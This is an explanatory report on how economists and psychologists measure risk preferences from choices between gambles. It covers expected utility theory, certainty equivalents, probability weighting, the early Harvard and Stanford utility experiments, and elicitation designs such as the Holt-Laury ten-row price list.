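# Choices between gambles as a way to measure risk preferences

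## What is a choice between gambles, and what can it reveal?

One of the main ways economists and psychologists study attitudes to risk is to ask people to choose between gambles. A researcher describes two options, states the amounts each can pay and the probability of each amount, and records which option a person picks. At least one option is a gamble, meaning that its payoff depends on chance, and the other may be a fixed sum. Researchers use these choices to infer a person's risk preference, which is how the riskiness of gambles affects the way the person ranks them. They also use the choices to test general theories of decision-making.

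A simple case comes from Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*. A person can have $45 for sure, or can toss a fair coin and win either $100 or nothing. Most people take the $45. The natural yardstick for this choice is the gamble's expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

The gamble would pay about $50 a play on average if someone played it many times, so a person who takes the sure $45 gives up $5 of expected value to avoid the risk. Economists call people risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. Anyone who takes $45 over this gamble would also take a sure $50, provided they would rather have $50 than $45, so they meet that definition. Turning down the $45 is less informative, because the person may still be mildly risk averse and would perhaps have accepted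 $48.

### Utility and the certainty equivalent

Expected value treats the hundredth dollar as worth exactly as much as the first. Expected utility theory, which Daniel Bernoulli put forward in 1738, drops that assumption. Each amount of money x has a utility u(x), its value to the person, and the person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. For a gamble that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, that sum is

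EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

If utility increases linearly with money, this rule ranks options the same way expected value does. A person is risk averse when their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

The square root function, which Bernoulli allowed, is a convenient example. Under it, $0 has a utility of 0, $25 a utility of 5 and $100 a utility of 10, so the first $25 is worth as much to the person as the next $75. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Since $25 also has a utility of 5, it is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person would find exactly as good as the gamble. The person would prefer a sure $45, which has a utility of about 6.7, to the gamble.

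Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to construct utility numbers like these from preferences between gambles instead of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a person who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for sure and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Similarly, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility halfway between those of the two amounts. The scale's starting point and units are arbitrary, so if two people both settle on $25, it doesn't follow that $100 means as much to one as to the other.

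### From choices to a number

A single choice cannot trace out a whole utility function, but with an assumption about the function's shape it narrows things down a good deal. Suppose that u(x) = x^a, where the exponent a differs from person to person. An exponent of 1 makes utility a straight line, and a lower one makes it concave. Taking the $45 then implies

45^a ≥ 0.5 × 100^a

Dividing both sides by 100^a gives 0.45^a ≥ 0.5, which is true only if a is at most ln 0.5 / ln 0.45, or about 0.87. If the same person prefers the same gamble to $30, then 0.30^a ≤ 0.5, so a must be at least about 0.58. Together, the two choices place her exponent between about 0.58 and 0.87, and her certainty equivalent between $30 and $45.

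| Exponent a | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice against $45 | Choice against $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (risk seeking) | $71 | gamble | gamble |
| 1 (straight line) | $50 | gamble | gamble |
| 0.7 | $37 | $45 | gamble |
| 0.5 (square root) | $25 | $45 | $30 |

The inequalities allow for equality because an indifferent person still has to pick an option. A choice therefore shows only that the person likes the chosen option at least as much as the other.

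More sure amounts between $30 and $45 would narrow the range, and researchers often present them together in a price list, a table of choices in which one amount changes from row to row. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) used a similar computerised method with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. The students compared each gamble with seven sure amounts, then with seven more closer to the point where they had switched. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the median certainty equivalent was $36, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.68 in the power function above.

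### What the inference takes for granted

The algebra for getting from a recorded choice to an exponent is easy, but the inference also requires several things to be true of the person who chose. The first is that she understood the options. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, an article in IZA World of Labor, warns that economists like theoretically elegant tasks and may fail to notice how hard they are for people without training in economics or mathematics. A coin toss is about as simple as a gamble can be, but a person who misreads it still gives an answer that looks just like a preference.

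She must also care only about the payoffs. If she would regret winning nothing after turning down a sure $45, the gamble's bad outcome is worse for her than a plain $0, and she may choose the $45 more to avoid regret than because of how she values money. Onlookers can also influence choices. The same article cites evidence that men take greater risks when attractive women are watching.

The person choosing may also have had no settled preference to begin with. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming, because the question has never come up. If a researcher made her choose, she would name one. Most people have probably given as little thought to the exact sum they would trade for a coin toss. Even someone with a firm preference may choose against it out of haste or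 inattention.

The calculations above also make a less obvious assumption, which is that utility depends only on the payoffs and not on the money she already has. Bernoulli applied the utility function to total wealth, and this makes a large difference. A person with square-root utility and $50 has a certainty equivalent of about $43 for the coin toss, not $25. If she has $1,000, it rises to about $49.40, and she would turn down the $45. So the same choice implies different curvature depending on what the researcher applies the utility function to. Many later models measure payoffs from a reference level, such as the person's present position.

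The total-wealth reading leads to absurd results when it is applied to small stakes, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and, however rich or poor she was, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, which seems like ordinary caution. She must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars, which hardly anyone would do. An exponent estimated from $100 gambles may describe choices about such gambles quite well, but it is a poor guide to how people value their lifetime wealth.

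### Curvature or weighting

Even if all of these assumptions are true, a single choice cannot show why the person avoided the risk. Someone might value every dollar equally but give the worse outcome of a coin toss twice as much weight as the better one. For her the gamble is worth ⅔ × $0 + ⅓ × $100, or about $33. As Birnbaum points out, she would take the $45, just as a person with concave utility would. She would also prefer the gamble to $30. Expected utility theory attributes all risk aversion to the curvature of the utility function, so a researcher who assumed it would assign her an exponent of about 0.63 and wrongly conclude that extra dollars mean less and less to her.

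One broad form of this idea, which psychologists and economists call probability weighting, is that people treat stated probabilities as if they were larger or smaller than they are. The difference between the two explanations matters because they correspond to different kinds of person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one coffee lover who cannot tolerate more than one cup, and another who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but hates to risk going without. Both prefer one cup for sure to a coin toss between none and two, but for very different reasons.

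Most people's choices may well reflect both curvature and probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two together using prospect theory, their own account of choice. Their median exponent for gains was 0.88, a slight curvature, and their median weighting function gives a stated probability of one half a weight of about 0.42. Together, these imply a certainty equivalent of about $37 for the coin toss, close to the $36 they observed. Curvature alone, with an exponent of 0.68, fits that one gamble equally well.

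Researchers can tell the explanations apart by varying the probabilities. For a 5% chance of $100, the exponent of 0.68 implies a certainty equivalent of a little over $1. The students' median was $14, well above the expected value of $5. No single exponent in the power function can produce both caution about the coin toss and eagerness for the long shot, but a rule that gives extra weight to small probabilities can. Researchers who want to explain risk aversion, rather than just record it, therefore need more than one gamble.

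### Three senses of "preference"

This report has so far used "preference" in more than one sense. In the thinnest sense, a preference is only a pattern of choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without reference to mental states, and a version of the idea survives in economics as revealed preference theory. On this view, saying that a person prefers $45 to the gamble means only that she takes, or would take, the $45.

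Others think of a preference as a state of mind that causes the choice. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, comparing mental states to electrons, which physicists treat as real although nobody observes them directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports one argument for this view, which is that people have preferences about things they can never choose between. For example, someone who has bought a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing but can't choose which happens.

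"Preference" can also mean a ranking that reflects a person's good, so that she is better off when she gets what she prefers. Welfare economists have often equated this ranking with what people choose, since choices are easy to observe and welfare is not. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* explains why this is a mistake. People miscalculate, and they act from weakness of will or on false beliefs. They also act from duty, or accept a harm to spare someone else, and in those cases they can get just what they chose and be worse off for it.

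Fanciullo borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill drinks water instead of wine with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. She preferred the wine in one ordinary sense, but in another she preferred the water, because the promise mattered to her and she acted on it. Now suppose that Jill had promised never to bet, and took the $45 for that reason. Her choice would put her exponent below 0.87, which might predict her next choice well enough but would be wrong as a description of how she feels about risk. Whether she would have been better off with the coin toss is a separate question.

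How much this matters depends on what the measurement is for. The pattern of choices is enough to predict more choices of the same kind. But a researcher who says that a woman bought insurance *because* she is risk averse needs risk aversion to be something that could have caused both her purchase and her answers in the laboratory. The most demanding use is in public policy, where governments use estimates of risk aversion to decide how far to reduce dangers to health or the environment. This treats choices as evidence of what is good for people, which needs a separate defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences concludes that no single notion of preference can be closely connected to both choice and welfare, because people's choices also express their concern for others, sense of justice and loyalty to traditions.

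### How people choose and how they should

Expected utility theory has also been used both as a descriptive theory of how people choose between gambles and as a normative theory of how a rational person would choose. Experiments can refute the descriptive theory, but when people's choices depart from the normative one, the mistake may be theirs rather than a flaw in the theory.

On the normative reading, either taking the $45 or tossing the coin can be rational, because the theory doesn't require a person's utility function to have any particular curvature. But it does rule out certain combinations of choices. If someone took $30 over the gamble and then took the gamble over $45, no utility function that rises with money could fit both choices.

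The harder normative question is whether a person who values every dollar equally can rationally take the $45. If utility measures how strongly she desires each sum, then expected utility theory implies that she has made a mistake, since the gamble offers more of what she wants on average. Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, reply that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Others regard utility as only a convenient summary of someone's preferences. For them, a person who consistently chooses this way has a concave utility function, whatever she says about how much she values money. Observing her choices can't settle the dispute, because supporters of all three positions can agree on every choice she makes.

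Even if expected utility theory is the right standard, it may not be good advice. Thoma notes that most people may be bad at working out their expected utilities, in which case they would do better by following simpler rules.

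## Why did pairs of gambles become the standard way to study risk preferences?

The researchers who first paid people to choose between gambles mainly wanted to measure utility. Economists had relied on the concept since the 1870s without agreeing on how to measure it. Choices between sure things show how a person ranks the options, but not how much more she values one than another. If she prefers $100 to $30 and $30 to nothing, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 fit her preferences, but so do 1,000, 1 and 0.

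Researchers can use gambles to measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. Suppose a person finds a sure $30 exactly as good as a 60% chance of $100 with nothing otherwise. On a scale where nothing has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, $30 then has a utility of 0.6. For that person, the gain in utility from nothing to $30 is one and a half times as large as the gain from $30 to $100.

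### How a ranking becomes a scale

This only works if her preferences hang together in certain ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), stated the conditions as axioms, which textbooks today usually put roughly as follows:

- She can rank any two gambles, and her ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
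- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage. Economists call this axiom independence.
- She cares only about the final probability of each prize, so a prize that requires two heads in a row is the same to her as a 25% chance of it.

Together, the axioms reduce every gamble to one number. Suppose a person finds $30 as good as a 60% chance of $100, and she is offered an even chance of $30 or $100. By the independence axiom, she can replace the $30 with that 60% chance without making the gamble better or worse. Her total chance of $100 is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. The same method converts any gamble on sums between $0 and $100 into some chance of $100, and she must prefer whichever gamble converts to the larger chance. On this scale, that chance is the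 gamble's expected utility.

Only the scale's zero and unit remain arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility or doubling them all changes no choice. Squaring them does, because she finds $30 and a 60% chance of $100 equally good, but the utility of $30 would fall to 0.36 while the gamble's stayed at 0.6. Celsius and Fahrenheit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives as examples of interval scales, also have arbitrary zeros and units.

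Ramsey had sketched a similar result in *Truth and Probability* (1926), without assuming that people accept stated probabilities. He looked for a statement whose truth a person doesn't care about in itself, and offered her two bets on it. One gave her a better prize if the statement was true and a worse one if it was false, and the other swapped the prizes. If she is indifferent between the bets, she must think the statement is as likely to be true as false. Ramsey could then use the statement like a fair coin to compare differences in utility, and could work out her other beliefs from her bets. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete". Ramsey's essay attracted wide attention only around 1950.

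The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1948 that measuring utility this way also tests the theory behind it. Moscati works through an example in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. A man is indifferent between $600 and a gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $500. If the utility of $500 is set at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, then $600 has a utility of 0.6. He is also indifferent between $1,000 and a gamble with a 20% chance of $10,000 and an 80% chance of $500, so $10,000 has a utility of 5. A gamble with a 12% chance of $10,000 and an 88% chance of $500 then has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. According to expected utility theory, he should therefore be indifferent between this gamble and $600. If he isn't, his preferences violate the theory.

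### From hats to cash

The practical technique came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, described a way to measure sensations by comparing stimuli two at a time. For example, a person looks at two lights and reports which is brighter. When she sees the same pair again, she may answer differently because she is inattentive or her sensitivity has changed briefly. Thurstone made use of this response noise by counting a light as brighter if she picked it more than half the time.

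In 1930 Thurstone tried pairwise comparison on an economic question. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how a woman hypothetically chose between a bundle such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes and each of more than 200 other combinations. Thurstone used her answers to map which bundles she valued equally, and did the same for hats and overcoats. Together, the two maps predicted her choices between shoes and overcoats quite well.

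In 1942, the economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected mainly to the use of imagined choices. They wanted "actual reactions to actual stimuli", since people cannot be sure what they would do in a situation they only imagine. But they also saw that a real experiment would be hard to run. If a child had to eat the combination of candy and ice cream he chose, the experimenter would need to repeat the offer day after day for him to learn what he liked, and this would yield only one observation. His tastes would change before there were enough observations. They concluded that a satisfactory experiment was probably impossible.

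Small gambles for cash avoid most of these difficulties. An experimenter can settle one in seconds, and someone who has just won a nickel usually wants another nickel about as much, which is not true of ice cream. Moscati found no reference to the 1942 critique in the papers of the first team to experiment with such gambles, but the two people who wrote the critique had both discussed the plans with the team.

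### Poker dice at Harvard

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran their experiment from February to May 1949 and reported the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Mosteller was a statistician who had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war, and Nogee was a doctoral student in psychology. The subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, a part-time military force. Each received a dollar at the start of a session and gambled with it.

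The experimenters showed subjects a card with a poker-dice hand, such as 66431, and a sum of money. A subject could refuse the bet at no cost, or roll five dice and try to beat the hand. He won the stated sum if he succeeded and lost 5 cents if he failed. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the chances of winning ranged from two in three to about one in a hundred. Subjects knew the odds, and a card in front of them showed whether each bet was better or worse than fair.

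Mosteller and Nogee held the odds fixed and varied the prize, because most people understand money better than probabilities. To find the point of indifference they borrowed Thurstone's idea. A subject was indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They gave refusing a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1, so that for a prize x with winning probability p, indifference means

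p·u(x) − (1 − p) = 0, and therefore u(x) = (1 − p)/p

If a player beats a hand one time in six, the prize that makes the player indifferent between betting and not betting has a utility of 5. A person who cared only about expected value would be indifferent at a prize of 25 cents, and someone who required a larger prize would have a concave utility curve up to that point. Seven hands gave seven points on each person's utility curve.

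The method produced a curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose answers were too erratic. The students' curves tended to be concave, which indicates risk aversion, while the Guardsmen's tended to be convex, which indicates risk seeking. The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs*, a 1950 news report, described students who insisted on fair odds and Guardsmen who would accept bad odds if the prize was interesting enough. The man who followed the odds most carefully won the least, which Mosteller attributed to the shortness of the experiment.

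Mosteller also told the newspaper that a dollar meant more to the Guardsmen. The measurements can't show this, because each person's curve has its own unit. Even the contrast between the groups is less clear than it sounds. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) compared the slopes of the published curves and found that all but one of the subjects were cautious about the smallest bets, and that thirteen took poor odds on slightly larger ones. The subjects had also played in groups of four or five and probably influenced each other, so they provided less independent evidence than fifteen people playing alone would have.

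In the second part of the experiment, Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets. The card now showed two hands, with one prize for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both. Mosteller and Nogee judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Friedman and Savage thought the results justified "mild optimism" about expected utility theory. Critics, including the French economist Maurice Allais, thought the results were inconclusive or too far removed from real decisions.

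A more specific problem was that the calculation assumes people act on the stated odds. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, found in the early 1950s that bettors' subjective probabilities differ from the mathematical ones. If so, the equation above has two unknowns, u(x) and p, and researchers cannot separate the curvature of u from probability weighting using the answers alone.

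### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to do better, and they gave their final account in a 1957 book, *Decision Making*. Their subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up through Stanford's employment service for two hours of stapling at a dollar an hour. On arrival, each could gamble with the $2 instead, but if he lost it all he would have to staple unpaid for the rest of the two hours. Only one person declined. The experimenters had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than $2 a session.

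The experimenters first needed an event that each student thought as likely as not, as Ramsey's method required. Coins failed because most students preferred either heads or tails, and odd and even numbers on a die had the same problem. So the team had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. If a student thinks the two are equally likely, an extra cent on either side should decide which he bets on. All nineteen students passed this test. The team also rotated in two more dice with other syllables to keep any one syllable from seeming lucky.

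If a person is indifferent between two gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs, then the payoffs of each gamble have the same total utility. Davidson and colleagues gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of +1. They then looked for a loss c such that an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. The utility of that loss is −3, since 1 − 3 = −1 − 1. Next they found a gain which, paired with that loss, was as good as an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing 4, so its utility is +3. Two more steps gave the amounts with utilities of −5 and +5.

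Only the first of these steps included a sure outcome as an option. Almost every choice at Harvard had been between a gamble and a sure thing, and in such choices a person's liking or dislike of gambling itself will sway the answer. When both options are gambles, this effect should roughly cancel out. Royden, Suppes and Walsh later proposed a way to measure the enjoyment of gambling directly, in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (1959).

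The students rarely changed their minds about a pair, so the experimenters could not define indifference as choosing each option half the time. Instead, they looked for the cent at which a student switched, which gave upper and lower bounds. They then checked whether the resulting amounts were consistent. For example, an even chance of the +1 and −5 amounts should be as good as an even chance of the −1 and −3 amounts, since both pairs add up to −4. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the checks. The table gives the bounds on their amounts in cents. The top row shows the amounts for someone who cares only about expected value.

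| Student | Utility −5 | Utility −3 | Utility +3 | Utility +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −24 | −14 | 16 | 26 |
| 1 | −18 to −15 | −11 to −10 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 18 |
| 2 | −34 to −30 | −12 to −11 | 12 to 18 | 31 to 36 |
| 3 | −18 to −11 | −8 to −7 | 10 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| 4 | −29 to −24 | −15 to −14 | 14 to 17 | 25 to 31 |
| 5 | −21 to −14 | −10 to −9 | 10 to 12 | 16 to 24 |
| 6 | −25 to −21 | −14 to −13 | 13 to 15 | 19 to 23 |
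| 7 | −18 to −7 | −7 to −6 | 7 to 14 | 10 to 23 |
| 8 | −25 to −21 | −14 to −13 | 14 to 17 | 23 to 28 |
| 9 | −35 to −29 | −12 to −11 | 16 to 18 | 43 to 50 |
| 10 | −26 to −20 | −15 to −14 | 14 to 15 | 20 to 27 |
| 11 | −22 to −19 | −14 to −13 | 11 to 13 | 18 to 22 |
| 12 | −21 to −13 | −12 to −11 | 8 to 12 | 11 to 15 |
| 13 | −34 to −23 | −14 to −13 | 13 to 17 | 23 to 32 |
| 14 | −16 to −13 | −10 to −9 | 12 to 15 | 20 to 24 |
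| 15 | −12 to −8 | −8 to −7 | 8 to 10 | 11 to 15 |

For student 1, the difference between losing 4 cents and losing 10 or 11 mattered as much as the difference between losing 4 cents and winning 6. So did the difference between winning 6 cents and winning 11 or 12. Ten students had curves of this general shape, meaning they were cautious about losses and keen on wins. Students 2 and 9 showed roughly the opposite pattern, and only students 4, 8 and 13 could have been following expected value throughout. The outer amounts are less certain than the inner ones because each step builds on the bounds from the step before.

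The experimenters retested some students after a few days to several weeks. In the 1955 report, seven of the eight students retested gave substantially the same answers, and three reproduced their earlier bounds exactly without any reminder. The exception, student 4, was a foreign student who had some difficulty with English. By the time the book was written, the count was nine out of ten. A utility curve that stays much the same for a few weeks probably didn't arise by chance in one session, though all of these students had already passed the checks once.

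Seven students also bet on one face of a four-sided die. Five gave answers consistent enough to yield a subjective probability, and four of those probabilities were below the true value of one quarter. This supports the decision not to assume that people's subjective probabilities match the stated odds.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Each offer depended on the student's previous answers, so he could guess that his choices affected what came next. The person making the offers knew which answers would support the theory. And since no two students faced quite the same offers, some of the differences between their curves may have come from differences in the offers.

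### Through psychology and back to economics

By the mid-1950s expected utility theory had become the standard account of risky choice in economics. The two experiments gave economists little reason to doubt it, and economists soon lost interest in measuring utility. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's 1964 study, in which two Yale students put selling prices on gambles, appeared in *Behavioral Science*, an interdisciplinary journal.

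Psychologists kept using gambles and began to study how people arrive at their answers. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on those bets. They argued that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. The experimenters at Stanford had tried to remove the effects of such habits of thought so that they could measure the utility curve, but now the habits themselves were the subject of the research.

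This work returned to economics in 1979, when Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in *Econometrica*, a leading journal in the field. Their evidence consisted largely of choices between two simple gambles, and Moscati notes that they cited both early experiments. Supporters of expected utility had defined their theory by axioms about gambles, so they could hardly dismiss evidence from choices between gambles as irrelevant.

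### Good reasons and convenient ones

The most important advantage of pairwise choice is that the axioms are statements about which of two gambles a person prefers, so people's choices are direct evidence of whether they follow the axioms. A questionnaire that asks whether someone enjoys taking risks may predict behaviour well, but it can't show whether they violate the independence axiom.

Stating the probabilities also helps separate tastes from beliefs. Someone who refuses to bet on a horse may dislike risk or may think the horse is unlikely to win. Using dice mostly rules out the second explanation, though not completely, as the trouble with coins showed.

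Choosing between gambles is also easy for the subject, who only has to pick an option and never has to name a price or describe her feelings. Some gambles are harder to judge than others, though. The Harvard subjects often gave different answers to the same bet, while the Stanford students, who only had to consider even chances, hardly ever did. It also helps that gambles can be paid out quickly and repeated easily. Mosteller and Nogee needed many repetitions to define indifference as they did. But when offers were repeated in the Stanford pilot studies, a run of wins or losses changed people's answers, so the team delayed most of the dice rolls until the student had finished choosing.

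Other features of the method owe more to convenience. Students were easy to recruit, and small stakes kept the experiments affordable. Money was a practical prize because an experimenter can adjust it a cent at a time and can assume that everyone wants more of it. Other prizes were harder to use. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, measured the utility of things other than money. In their experiment with classical records, seven music students made so many circular choices that it was difficult even to rank the records. This is a good reason to begin with money, but it doesn't show that people treat other risks the same way.

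Habit probably also helped make pairs of gambles standard. Once the main theories had been tested on gambles, anyone with a new theory had to explain the same kind of data, and the easiest way to challenge that theory was with another pair of gambles. The psychologist Lola Lopes later compared the gamble's role in risk research to the fruit fly's in genetics.

Despite these advantages, a bet of a few cents does not resemble a decision about a house or a career. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Ellsberg raised this objection in 1958, and Suppes largely agreed. In 1961 he called for measurements of utility in "weighty and significant decisions". He predicted that researchers in government and industry would soon carry them out, but they did not.

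## How are choices turned into a measure of risk aversion?

The experimenters at Harvard and Stanford traced a whole utility curve for each person. Most researchers since then have wanted something simpler: a single number for how risk averse someone is, so that they can compare people or see whether the number goes with behaviour such as buying shares. The number they use most is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written r, which comes from this utility function:

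u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

This is the power function from earlier with an exponent of 1 − r, so a higher r means more curvature. Dividing by 1 − r keeps utility rising with money when r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, the natural logarithm replaces the function. A person who follows expected value has an r of 0, one with square-root utility has an r of 0.5, and a risk seeker has a negative r.

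### One choice, or one pick from a menu

The simplest design is a single question. An example in IZA World of Labor is a choice between an even chance of $100 or nothing and an even chance of $70 or $20. The second gamble is worth $5 less on average, but its payoffs are closer together. A person with an r of about 0.16 would find the two equally good, so the choice shows whether someone's r is above or below that value. That may be enough for comparing large groups, but it gives very little information about any one person.

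A menu of gambles gets more out of one decision. The economist Hans Binswanger used menus with low-income farmers in South Asia around 1980, and Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman later made a six-gamble version popular. Every gamble on the menu is an even chance of two amounts. The first pays the same either way, and the next four offer a higher average with a wider spread. The last has a wider spread than the fifth but the same average, so only a risk seeker should want it. A menu might look like this:

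| Even chance of | Expected value | Values of r for which it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| $28 or $28 | $28 | above 3.46 |
| $24 or $36 | $30 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| $20 or $44 | $32 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| $16 or $52 | $34 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| $12 or $60 | $36 | 0 to 0.50 |
| $2 or $70 | $36 | below 0 |

The range of r for each gamble comes from comparing it with the gambles next to it. Someone who picks the gamble paying $16 or $52 must like it at least as much as the one paying $20 or $44, so her r is at most 0.71, and at least as much as the one paying $12 or $60, so her r is at least 0.50.

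An investment task works in much the same way. The subject receives a sum of money and can put any part of it into an asset that has an even chance of paying two and a half times the investment or nothing. Each amount she could invest produces a different gamble, so she is in effect choosing from a very long menu. But the task can't identify risk seekers, because someone who cared only about expected value would also invest everything.

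Menus are attractive mainly because people find even chances easy to understand. However, the measure is coarse, with only six possible results in the table above. Each person also makes only one pick, so she cannot contradict herself, and researchers cannot tell a random pick from a deliberate one.

### The ten-row price list

The best-known price list is in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Each of its ten rows offers a choice between two gambles. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have a 10% chance of the higher payoff in the first row, 20% in the second, and so on. In the tenth row the higher payoff is certain, so anyone who chooses option A is turning down $3.85 for $2.00.

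Option A is the safer one, since its two payoffs are close together. It also has the higher expected value at first. In the fourth row the comparison is

A: 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76
B: 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60

and in the fifth row A is worth $1.80 and B about $1.98. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, therefore takes A four times and switches to B in the fifth row.

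A person with square-root utility holds out longer. Taking the square roots of the payoffs, the sixth row gives

A: 0.6 × 1.414 + 0.4 × 1.265 = 1.354
B: 0.6 × 1.962 + 0.4 × 0.316 = 1.304

so she still prefers A. In the seventh row A comes to 1.369 and B to 1.468, and she switches. Other people switch there too. Anyone with an r above 0.41 prefers A in the sixth row, and anyone with an r below 0.68 prefers B in the seventh, so a person who makes six safe choices and then switches has an r somewhere between the two. The table gives the range for each number of safe choices. It also gives the share of the 175 subjects in Holt and Laury's first sessions who made that many, averaged over the two times they filled in the list at these payoffs.

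| Safe choices | First row with option B | Range of r | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | below −0.95 | 1% |
| 2 | 3 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% |
| 3 | 4 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% |
| 4 | 5 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% |
| 7 | 8 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% |
| 9 or 10 | 10 or never | above 1.37 | 1% |

About two thirds of the subjects made more than four safe choices, so most were risk averse even when only a few dollars were at stake.

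The ranges hold only if r stays the same when all payoffs grow by the same factor, which is what "relative" means here. Holt and Laury designed the experiment partly to test that assumption, and the assumption failed when they paid much larger sums.

The first time they filled in the list, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects, a total that includes later sessions, went back to A after choosing B, even though B had become more attractive. No value of r can produce that pattern. Most of these 28 had a clear block of A answers and a clear block of B answers, with one or two answers out of place near the boundary, so Holt and Laury used the total number of safe choices as their measure for everyone. Leaving the 28 out changed the averages very little.

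Researchers who want one number per person often use the middle of that person's range. Zeytoon-Nejad (2025), in *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion*, did this with 88 students at North Carolina State University, using three kinds of ten-row list. The average was 0.52 for men and 0.69 for women. This 0.17 gap is smaller than the width of any one range in the table, so it could only show up as an average over many people. The ranges at the two ends have no middle, so the researcher has to make up a value for them.

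### Separate pairs and adaptive designs

A price list shows people where its creator expects them to switch from one option to the other. Researchers can avoid this by presenting unrelated pairs of gambles one at a time, with different payoffs and probabilities. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 such questions and then repeated them all on another occasion. With that many answers, a researcher can fit a separate model to each person and compare expected utility with theories that need more parameters.

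Answering every row of a list takes time, and many of the answers add little information. Someone who takes option A in the fifth row of Holt and Laury's list will almost certainly take it in the first, so asking about the first row adds almost nothing. Adaptive designs use each answer to choose the next pair. The simplest kind roughly halves the remaining range with each question. A person who never contradicts herself can make anywhere from zero to ten safe choices on the ten-row list, which gives eleven possible results, and four well-chosen questions are enough to identify hers.

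With halving, if a subject misreads the first question, all her later questions will come from the wrong half of the range, and nobody can detect the mistake from her answers. A subject who realizes that her answers affect later offers, as the Stanford students could have, may also answer in a way that gets her better offers.

### How often people change their answers

People don't always give the same answer when they face the same question again, which complicates all of these designs. In experiments that repeat pairs of gambles, like Orme and Hey's, people typically change about a quarter of their answers from one occasion to the next.

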